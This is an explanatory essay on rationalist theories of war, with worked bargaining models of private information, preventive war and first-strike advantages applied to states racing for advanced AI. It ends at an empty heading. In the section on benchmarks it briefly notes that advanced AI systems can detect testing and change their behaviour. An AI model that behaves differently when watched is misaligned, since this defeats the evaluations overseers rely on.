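# Rationalist explanations of war and conflict between actors with advanced AI

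## Why is war a puzzle for rational actors?

Rationalist explanations of war are theories in international relations that try to explain why wars happen between actors who know that fighting would harm them and would rather avoid that harm. War kills people, destroys property and uses up money on both sides, and most wars end in a settlement of some kind. If the two sides agreed to the same settlement beforehand, both would be better off because they would avoid these losses. A rationalist explanation has to show what keeps them from agreeing.

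In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon framed the problem the way most later work does. He set aside two familiar accounts of war: that leaders are irrational, and that leaders enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He did not dismiss either account, but he wanted to know whether war could still happen between states whose leaders reason well and consider all the losses.

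Researchers have since applied the theory to states racing to build advanced AI, to people facing AI systems with power of their own, and to AI systems in dispute with one another. It fits such different parties because it requires only that each party wants something the other also wants, can fight for it, and loses something by fighting.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute something they can split, such as territory. Let x be A's share, between 0 and 1, so that B holds 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, both greater than zero. A's expected payoff from war is therefore p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB.

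A prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than p − cA. B prefers a settlement to war if it gets more than 1 − p − cB, which means A gets less than p + cB. Any division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB is therefore better than war for both. These divisions make up the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 1. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. A then expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, which total 0.8 because the war destroys 0.2. Any peaceful deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both sides better off. A 60–40 split, for instance, gives each side 0.1 more than war would.

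Relative power determines where the range lies, and the costs of war determine its width. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. A can now get a better deal but has no more reason to fight than before. In the model, each side's costs are a fraction of what the prize is worth to that side, so a war that costs A 10 units counts as 0.1 if A values the prize at 100 units, and as 0.01 if A values it at 1,000.

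The result needs some assumptions, and Fearon considered none of those he listed especially strong. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. The stakes must be divisible enough that some feasible deal falls inside the range. Each side must also be a unitary actor, a single decision-maker who bears the whole cost of a war. A leader who stands to gain office or glory from fighting has a lower cost than the country does, perhaps even a negative one, which can make the range vanish.

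The parties must also not be risk-seeking. The example above treats them as risk-neutral, so they value a sure half the same as an even chance of everything. If they are risk-averse, the range of deals both prefer to war is wider. For example, if A's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, A will accept anything above 0.25 rather than fight. If it grows with the square of its share, A is risk-seeking and will fight rather than accept less than about 0.707. B will concede at most 0.70, so no deal is possible. Fearon doubted that many leaders have been risk-seeking in this way, since the gamble could end in losing a war, but he allowed that Hitler may have been an exception.

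### Why the usual explanations fall short

International politics has no government above the states, a condition scholars call anarchy. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Man, the State, and War* that under anarchy "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". This explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose to when a deal would leave both better off. No court enforces the 60–40 split in the example, yet neither side gains by attacking as long as the odds and the losses from fighting stay the same. Arms spirals, in which one state's weapons frighten its neighbour into attacking, don't explain the choice either. If the first state foresaw the attack, it had every reason to bargain, and if it didn't, the war resulted from a miscalculation.

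The expectation of gain, another common explanation for war, gives a state a reason to renegotiate but doesn't by itself explain why it fights. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of the prize and expects 0.5 on average from a war, so it expects to gain by attacking. B expects only 0.3 from a war, so it would do better to concede part of its share. Both would prefer a settlement that gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. Something else must prevent such a settlement for A's expected gain to lead to war.

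A war is puzzling even when a leader starts it gladly, as a good bet, because both countries could have had the same outcome without the damage. This undercuts the distinction historians often draw between wars that leaders wanted and wars that they stumbled into, where only the unwanted ones are thought puzzling.

Miscalculation comes closer to explaining war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. An example that Fearon used shows how such disagreement could lead to a fight. Two people can split $100 between them, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. At even odds, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

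Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win a war, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. Fearon found it entirely plausible that analysts could read the same facts differently because war is complicated, but he counted this as a limit on rationality. Both parties would gain by sharing what they know, because a shared estimate would reveal deals that both prefer to fighting. Sharing information could also correct mistakes about a rival's willingness to fight. In 1914, for example, German leaders could have asked Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Since ignorance alone does not explain why rational parties fight, the cause must be whatever stops them from sharing what they know.

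### Three candidate answers

Rational states may fail to reach a peaceful settlement because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. A state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength and its resolve, meaning how much cost or risk it will bear to get its way. It may also have reason to hide its strength, if showing a weapon would let the rival prepare for it. Rivals therefore tend to discount what it says. On 18 July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. A state that cannot tell a warning from a bluff still has to decide how much to demand, and a demand that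 is a good gamble on average will sometimes meet an opponent who would rather fight than accept it.

A commitment problem can prevent a settlement even when nobody is lying or misinformed, because one side would later gain by breaking the agreement and nothing can stop it from doing so. The problem can arise when whoever strikes first has a large advantage, when one side is growing stronger and will be able to demand more later, or when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of its main reasons was that it did not trust him to stop there rather than use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although on Fearon's reading both sides clearly wished to avoid it.

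The last candidate is indivisible stakes, where the parties cannot split or share what they are fighting over without destroying its value. If A must have all of the prize or none of it, neither outcome falls between 0.5 and 0.7, and war may be the best that either side can do. For example, a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one of them could hold, set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepted the logic but found this explanation the least convincing, because rivals can usually add payments, trade one issue against another or draw lots. When they do not, he suspected that the obstacle was more often domestic politics than the nature of the stakes.

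### When war gets cheaper

Military automation directly affects the cost terms of the model. Autonomous weapons can fight without a soldier at the controls. According to *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, leaders who use them lose fewer lives on the battlefield, spend less money and equipment, and face less political trouble at home. Lindsay (2024) concludes in *The More Dismal Science* that if AI lowers the cost of war for both sides, the bargaining range must shrink. The table keeps A's chance of winning at 0.6 and varies only the costs.

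| Case | A's cost | B's cost | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| Automation halves both costs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| War is nearly free for both | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Only A automates | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| A automates and does B more damage | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.58 to 0.80 |

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war narrows as war becomes less costly, but it stays open as long as war costs either side anything. If both sides are cautious, it stays open even when war costs nothing, because a settlement spares them the gamble. For example, if each side's satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, both prefer any deal between 0.36 and 0.84 to a war without costs at these odds.

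Even a bargaining range as narrow as 0.02 leaves room for a deal if the parties know the odds and can trust each other's promises. A wider range leaves room for a deal even when the parties overestimate their chances of winning. In the starting example, the two sides' estimates of their own chances must add up to more than 1.2 before every deal looks worse than war to one of them. When war costs each side only 0.01, the estimates need only add up to more than 1.02. Fearon also showed that if A does not know B's costs, low enough costs for A always leave some risk of war.

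A larger prize has the same effect as lower costs of war, because costs matter relative to the stakes. With advanced AI, the larger prize may matter more than drones do. In the model, a government that came to believe the lead in AI was worth ten times any earlier prize would act as if the costs of war had fallen to a tenth of their earlier level.

It is less certain that automation will lower the costs of war. Lindsay pointed out that AI also lets each side destroy more of what the other has, which widens the bargaining range, as in the last row of the table. In Ukraine, both armies have used drones in a costly war of attrition. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expected that where machines do lower the costs, conflict would become more frequent and less decisive, because low-cost fighting reveals little about how much either side cares. But he did not expect the costs to stay low,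 because an enemy who can find only machines on the battlefield will look for targets that hurt more, most obviously civilians. This argument is theoretical, and as he noted, no war has ever been fought without human combatants. Lindsay cites some evidence for the prediction about civilians, from research in which militants under drone attack tended to carry out more terrorist attacks.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, used a game-theoretic model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the prospects of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting. Each effect was marginal and none was guaranteed. The effect of lower costs fits the simple model. In that model, however, better prospects of success only move the bargaining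 range, so they should lead to war only if the parties fail to adjust their deal to the new odds.

### The parties and the terms

Most of the writing on AI and war concerns states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a United States that is about to acquire very powerful AI before anyone else, and rivals who might attack to prevent it. Private companies are building these systems, but Patell and Guest doubt that this changes much, because the government can buy what the companies make and rivals may not distinguish between the two. They cite a study of Chinese military researchers who treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

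*Conflict*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, lists shifts in power, information problems and indivisible stakes as things that could lead people and AI agents into conflict instead of negotiation. Fearon gives the same three explanations for war between states, and the textbook also applies them to conflict between AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that general progress in AI may not fix bargaining failure by default, because it comes from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of ability.

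AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though the exact threshold varies somewhat between papers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets it at the level of the median person, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* requires such a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

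A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. In the model, this might mean that A has a 0.99 chance of victory at a cost of 0.01. A would then accept no less than 0.98 of the prize, so peace would still be possible, but B could keep at most 0.02. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could give any state such a lead, because the state would also have to make retaliation bearable, including nuclear retaliation. They add that rivals might still fear such a lead.

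A fast transition takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, while a slow one takes many years. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether to expect explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, leans towards the fast end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the group's estimate that, at full speed, it would take about a year and a half to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The pace matters for bargaining because it limits how far the odds of victory can move before the parties can strike a new deal. But capability and military power need not rise together. Sarma and colleagues treat how fast AI improves and how fast it changes the economy and society as separate questions, and experts disagree about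 both.

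## Would actors with advanced AI know each other's strength and resolve?

A bargaining range helps only if the parties can tell roughly where it lies. If each side has private information about its strength or costs, they may fail to agree on a deal within the range and go to war, even though neither makes a mistake.

### A gamble on the other side's costs

Suppose again that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that fighting would cost A 0.1. B's cost is either 0.05 (high resolve) or 0.25 (low resolve), and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Fearon analysed this game with a continuous range of possible costs, but two are enough to show the logic.

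If B's cost is low, war is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 to B, so B will accept any demand up to 0.65. If B's cost is high, war is worth 0.15 to B, so B will accept any demand up to 0.85. A therefore has two demands worth considering, 0.65 and 0.85. In the last column of the table, A believes there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high.

| A's demand | A's payoff if B's cost is high | A's payoff if B's cost is low | A's average payoff |
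|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 (B accepts) | 0.65 (B accepts) | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 (B accepts) | 0.50 (war) | 0.71 |

The tougher demand pays better on average, so A makes it and runs a 40% risk of war.

For the general rule, let h be the chance that B's cost is high, and let cL and cH be the two possible costs. The safe demand gives A p + cL. The tough one gives A p + cH with probability h, and p − cA with probability 1 − h. The tough demand is better when

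h(p + cH) + (1 − h)(p − cA) > p + cL,

which simplifies to

h > (cL + cA) / (cH + cA).

With these numbers the threshold is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, and it does not depend on p, the odds of victory. A and B can therefore agree completely about who would win and still go to war, which contradicts Blainey's view that war requires a disagreement about strength. The war is still wasteful, because if B's cost turns out to be low, both sides would have preferred any deal that gave A between 0.50 and 0.65.

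The gamble becomes more attractive as A's cost of war falls. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. If A's cost is 0.1, its best demand is 0.70 and the risk of war is about 33%. If automation cuts A's cost to 0.02, its best demand rises to 0.74 and the risk of war to about 47%.

The same trade-off arises when A is unsure of B's strength. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) worked out this version in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. Suppose B's chance of winning is either 0.25 or 0.75, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A can keep 0.35 by offering what a strong B would accept, or demand 0.85, which only a weak B would accept. Demanding 0.85 gives A more on average unless A thinks B is more than about 71% likely to be strong. If B's chance of winning were either 0.45 or 0.55, the cut-off would be only about 33%. The wider the range of strengths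 B might have, the more willing A is to gamble, and advanced AI could make that range very wide.

### Why B cannot simply tell A

B could announce its costs before A makes its demand, but A would learn nothing from this. If A asked less of a rival that claimed to have low costs, a rival with high costs would claim the same. Fearon proved that in this game, as long as A does not pick its demand at random, the demand and the risk of war stay the same whatever B says. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president has reason to say this whether or not he would risk a great deal for the lead in AI.

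A message is informative about a state's resolve only if a less resolved state would be unwilling to send it. Governments can send such a message by mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their reputation at home on standing firm. But the moves that best distinguish a resolved state from a bluffer often create a real danger of war. Some states even fight to be believed. Fearon suggested that a rising state may seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and that a small state may fight a losing war to become known as hard to subdue.

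Strength is even harder to reveal, because revealing it can help the opponent counter it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But it could not use this knowledge to bargain, because the Russians would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

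A state with secret access to its rival's military networks would be in much the same position as Japan, because the rival would cut off that access as soon as it saw proof of it. Using a new AI training method as leverage has a similar drawback, because a convincing demonstration may help the rival copy the method.

### Can both sides be optimistic?

Russia's and Japan's estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than 1. Scholars call this mutual optimism and disagree about whether it can lead rational leaders to war. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argued that it cannot and illustrated the point with a dice game.

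Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on who has the higher number, and each pays a small fee. Alice should not bet on a 4, even though it beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to only two. Bob will not bet on a 3 or less, so if he is willing to bet, her 4 can only tie or lose. Bob reasons the same way and will not bet on a 4 either, so a 5 can also only tie or lose. That leaves only the 6s. Two 6s would tie and waste the fee, so they never bet.

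A rival's willingness to fight is evidence that a leader's own chances of winning are worse than they seemed, and a leader who takes this into account will prefer to settle. Fey and Ramsay showed that this holds even for leaders who process information imperfectly in certain ways. Their result assumes that war happens only if both sides choose to stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement until war starts. They adopted these assumptions to isolate the effect of optimism and did not claim that they hold in every crisis.

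Slantchev and Tarar objected that these assumptions let one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. They modelled a crisis in which a state satisfied with the status quo can always reopen talks after its rival rejects an offer. War never occurs in this model, but the satisfied state never concedes anything, and its rival gets less than it could expect from fighting. If the rival can attack, as real states can, war becomes possible. In their simplest model, it occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic, meaning that one believes its opponent is probably weak and the opponent is in fact strong.

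In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) still rejected the explanation, arguing that mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war when either side can start one. The dispute is partly about what "mutual optimism" should mean, since Fey and Ramsay never denied that private information matters. For rivals with advanced AI, the more practical question is whether a state can keep its opponent talking. It cannot if the opponent can attack without warning, for example through a cyberattack, so Slantchev and Tarar's assumptions seem more realistic.

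Leaders also may not reason as Alice does. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness as a sign that the rival was stronger than they had thought, though they often took it as a sign of resolve.

### What a rival can see

Computing power is the most visible part of a country's strength in AI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems contain more than 100,000 AI chips and use as much electricity as a medium-sized city. Buildings large enough to house them are hard to hide from satellites.

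*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. These units indicate how much heat the equipment inside can give off, and therefore how much power it can use. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

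Their estimate was the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit of computing power. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, so Colossus 2 is clearly larger. Outsiders can also estimate chip production. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

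National totals are much less certain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own count of more than 1,000 sites comes to over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. These figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI. Chinese companies also lease data centres abroad and rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western cloud providers, and none of this would show up in pictures of China.

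The owner of a data centre may not be its user. Epoch AI lists the AI company Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* that the site's capacity roughly quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026.

### What stays hidden

What a state can do with its computing power depends on its algorithms, on how it divides its chips between training new models and running existing ones, and on models it has built but not released. Satellite images of cooling towers show none of this. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many different users, and a satellite image cannot show whether the military is one of them.

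Rendall and colleagues note that, unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. They especially worry about secret cyberattacks. One side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had compromised its systems, so both might expect to win.

Actors cannot reliably judge each other's strength from benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models. Rendall and colleagues consider current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often off target. They also note that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. A more basic problem for military purposes is that a benchmark measures how well a model performs a fixed set of tasks, whereas the odds in a war depend on whether the armed forces have built the model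 into their weapons and planning, how many copies they can run, and how well the enemy adapts. Public scores also cover only the models that outsiders can test. Two states with equal scores could therefore differ greatly in military strength, and a state that trails on every benchmark might still have better cyber weapons.

Resolve may be even harder to judge, because a government's willingness to fight over AI depends on what it expects AI to bring. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. A government that takes the idea seriously may risk much more to stop a rival's project than one that dismisses it. Outsiders may be unable to tell which view a government holds, and its own officials may disagree. If one party is itself an AI system, even its basic aims may be uncertain.

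### When better information adds to the danger

If private information causes wars, states could reduce the risk of war by learning more about each other's AI, but this may increase the risk of an accident. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. The paper uses "disaster" to mean an accident with the technology, not a war.

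Each state in the model starts with some research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner then deploys the technology, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that deployment goes well. If it goes badly, both states get nothing. If it goes well, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus the enmity between them, so bitter rivals gain little from each other's success.

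Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither. When both sides' capabilities are public, the states may learn that one is far ahead. The laggard then has little hope of winning by neglecting safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But if they learn that they are almost level, both have a strong reason to sacrifice safety.

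Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. Public information is safer than private information if luck plays a large part in who wins, but it can be more dangerous if the slightly better performer almost always wins. In the extreme case where the slightest edge guarantees victory and enmity is 0.9, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.09 then means a 90% chance of disaster, a lead of 0.45 means a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.9 or more removes the risk. On average, the risk is never greater when states know no one's capability, including their own, than when each state knows only its own.

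The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. More openness might have slowed that race. In contrast, information sped up the space race in 1957, when the launch of the satellite Sputnik showed the Americans that the Soviets were further along than they had thought. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite project that had been running late. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

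This model suggests that if small leads in AI turn out to be decisive, disclosure that helps rivals find a settlement could also lead them to take more risks with the technology. It does not show that better information makes war more likely, because the states in it cannot bargain with or attack each other.

### Could AI reduce the uncertainty?

AI can help governments analyse satellite images, intercepted messages and financial records. Rendall and colleagues expect that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the errors and emotions that distort human judgement. But they also think that leaders in a crisis could face huge amounts of AI-generated data with little time to decide, and that AI could enable deception on a large scale, including by third parties who want the two sides to fight.

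In the bargaining model, even honest and fairly accurate intelligence can either lower or raise the risk of war. Suppose A's analysts can tell whether B's costs are high or low, and are right 80% of the time. In the first example, where A saw a 60% chance that B's costs were high, A will now make the tough demand only when the analysts report high costs, and the risk of war falls from 40% to 8%. But if A had started with an estimate of 40%, it would have made the safe demand without the analysts, with no risk of war. With the analysts, a report of high costs raises A's estimate to about 73%, which is enough to make the tough demand worthwhile, and the overall risk of war rises to 12%. Only perfect intelligence would remove the risk in both cases.

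The effect of AI also depends on which side has better intelligence about the other. Russia and Japan judged their chances in a war differently in 1904 partly because Japan's intelligence service was so much better. If AI gave one state a far clearer view of its rival than the rival had of it, their estimates could move further apart, and the better-informed state might be unable to explain its confidence without revealing its sources. AI would be more likely to help if both sides could use it to check the same facts, such as the number of chips in a data centre. It would do less to reveal what a government is willing to risk, because that may depend on decisions its leaders have not yet made.

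## Why can a rapid shift in power make peace impossible?

Even if A and B know everything about each other's strength and resolve, a commitment problem can still lead them to war. The simplest case is when one of them is about to become stronger.

Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that theorists had concentrated too heavily on private information. In most of their models, rivals who know everything about each other never fight, so war should become less likely as they learn more about each other. But in 1939 Britain came closer to war as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to satisfy Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by private information. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least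 five years, by which time the fighters had usually learned how strong and determined their opponents were.

### The condition for war

A preventive war is an attack now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose A is rising and B is declining, and they divide a prize worth 1 every year. B would win a war with probability d this year and d′ from next year on. A war settles the division for good and reduces B's payoff by c in every year from then on. Both sides discount the future by a factor δ, so a payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff now.

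If B attacks now, it expects d − c every year, which adds up to (d − c)/(1 − δ).

If B holds back, the most that A can concede this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, A needs to give B only what B could get by fighting then, which is d′ − c a year. In today's terms, those later years are worth δ(d′ − c)/(1 − δ) to B. So B attacks if

(d − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(d′ − c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

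d − δd′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

(If d′ is smaller than c, B would rather accept nothing next year than fight, so zero replaces d′ − c.) Fearon derived a version of this condition with a one-time cost of war instead of a yearly one.

If d = 0.5, δ = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11 and an immediate war is worth 4 to B.

| B's chance of winning from next year | d − δd′ | Most that B can get without war | Result |
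|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.068 | 4.42 | Peace is possible |
| 0.433 | 0.110 | 4.00 | The limit |
| 0.10 | 0.410 | 1.00 | War |

B will tolerate a drop of at most about 0.067 in its chance of winning in one year. If its chance falls only to 0.48, A can keep the peace by giving B 0.58 of the prize this year and 0.38 every year afterwards.

If B's chance of winning a war falls to 0.1 next year, no offer can prevent war now, although both sides would gain from a deal. The prize is worth 10 over all years. If war costs A as much as it costs B, each side expects 4 from fighting, while a permanent even split would give each of them 5. A would promise that split today. But B knows that from next year it could gain nothing by fighting, so A could break the promise and take everything.

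Fearon wrote that a declining state, like B in this model, fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than an attack. His example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to go on to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much more of the world's oil could have charged more for it. B would distrust A whatever its character, because almost any government in A's position would use its new leverage. B has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, A would not press for them, and B would have no reason to attack now.

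The limit also depends on who gets the benefit of avoiding war once power has shifted. The calculation above gives all of it to A. If B got it instead, B would keep d′ + 0.1 a year and could tolerate a fall to about 0.233. Powell's general condition covers this case, the most favourable to B. War is unavoidable if the rising side's future value of fighting, discounted by a year, exceeds its present value of fighting by more than the surplus that peace preserves. In the example the surplus is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. A fall to 0.233 raises A's war value from 4 to 6.67, which is worth 6 today, so the increase of 2 equals the surplus.

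### Sudden jumps and slow slides

Whether a shift in power causes war depends more on how far power moves before the two sides can strike a new deal than on how far it moves in the end. Suppose B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over ten years, by 0.04 a year. A can then compensate B for each step by giving it a share of the prize that starts at 0.76 in the first year and ends at 0.40 in the tenth. The same fall in a single year causes a war. The pace of AI progress affects the condition by changing the gap between d and d′.

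More frequent talks do not help much by themselves. If A and B met every month instead of every year, power would shift less between meetings, but A would have only a month's worth of the prize to offer. With the numbers above, B would still tolerate a decline of only a little over 0.06 a year. More frequent talks help if the shift comes in steps small enough for A to compensate B for each one.

Krainin (2015) found that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay. Suppose, in the version of the example that favours B, that B's chance of winning falls by 0.15 a year for three years, from 0.5 to 0.05. No single step is large enough to cause a war on its own. But if A handed over the entire prize for all three years, B would gain 2.71, and the best terms it could expect afterwards would add only 1.09. The total of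 3.80 is less than the 4 that B expects from fighting at once.

A test that looks only one year ahead can therefore fail to predict a war. But the speed of the decline still matters, because a slow enough decline gives A time to make the necessary concessions.

War can be delayed when both sides see a sudden shift in power coming. If B's chance of winning will stay at 0.5 for five years and then drop to 0.1, B loses nothing by waiting to attack until just before the drop. Anything A pays B in the meantime won't prevent the war, since B can take the money and attack anyway.

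### How often does this cause wars?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. *Putin's Preventive War* gives later examples, including China's intervention in Korea in 1950, to keep American forces away from its border, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, before Egypt could absorb a large new supply of arms.

Fearon was more cautious about the First World War. German leaders did fear the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have meant little once Russia was stronger. Yet at the start of the July crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. On this reading, the commitment problem and private information both contributed to the war. Fear of decline made German leaders more willing to take a risk, and private information kept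 them from judging how large it was.

### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift instantly if whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. A state attacks pre-emptively when it thinks its rival is about to attack and that it would do better by striking first. Fearon compared the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings do not help, because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

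Let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and ps its chance if B does. A will refrain from attacking only if its share of the prize is more than pf − cA. B will refrain only if A's share is less than ps + cB. No settlement can hold if

pf − ps > cA + cB,

that is, if the gain from striking first exceeds both sides' costs together.

Suppose war costs each side 0.1 of what is at stake, and A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.55 if B did. Any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 is then stable. If the two probabilities are instead 0.72 and 0.48, A will attack unless its share is at least 0.62, and B will attack unless A's share is at most 0.58, so no division is stable. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, because they cannot both strike first, but neither can rely on the other to keep them. If automation reduced each side's cost to 0.02, a gap of only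 0.05 between the two probabilities would rule out a stable deal. A cyberattack that works only while the target is unaware of the weakness could create such a gap.

Powell showed that an advantage to striking first creates the same problem as preventive war, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first and so shifts power towards the rival. He also treated indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. Rivals could avoid the losses of war by drawing lots for the prize, with the same odds of winning as in a war, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

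Not every advantage for the attacker has this effect. If attacking simply takes fewer resources than defending, the range of stable deals narrows but does not disappear. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely, cautious leaders may find war less attractive.

Fearon also doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of stable deals, so that other problems, such as a misread bluff, more easily lead to war.

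### Shifts inside a state and the price of deterrence

Leaders may face a commitment problem at home even if the balance between states is steady. Suppose a ruling faction receives 90% of the state's resources while in office and 10% out of office. It has a 50% chance of staying in office after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. The state would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. By the formula in Powell's model, the faction would reject any settlement that gave its country less than about 0.89 of the prize, but the rival state would concede at most 0.64. The domestic opposition would gain by promising the rulers a better share after they left office, but it could not bind itself to keep that promise.

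Powell also described a route to war that needs no shift in power. Most bargaining models include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of weapons. Suppose two very patient states must arm forever to deter each other, and attacking brings no advantage. At least one of them will prefer war if it would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms, for example if they spend 15% on arms every year and war would destroy 10%. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. An expensive and endless race in military AI could create the same temptation to go to war.

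### Bargaining over power itself

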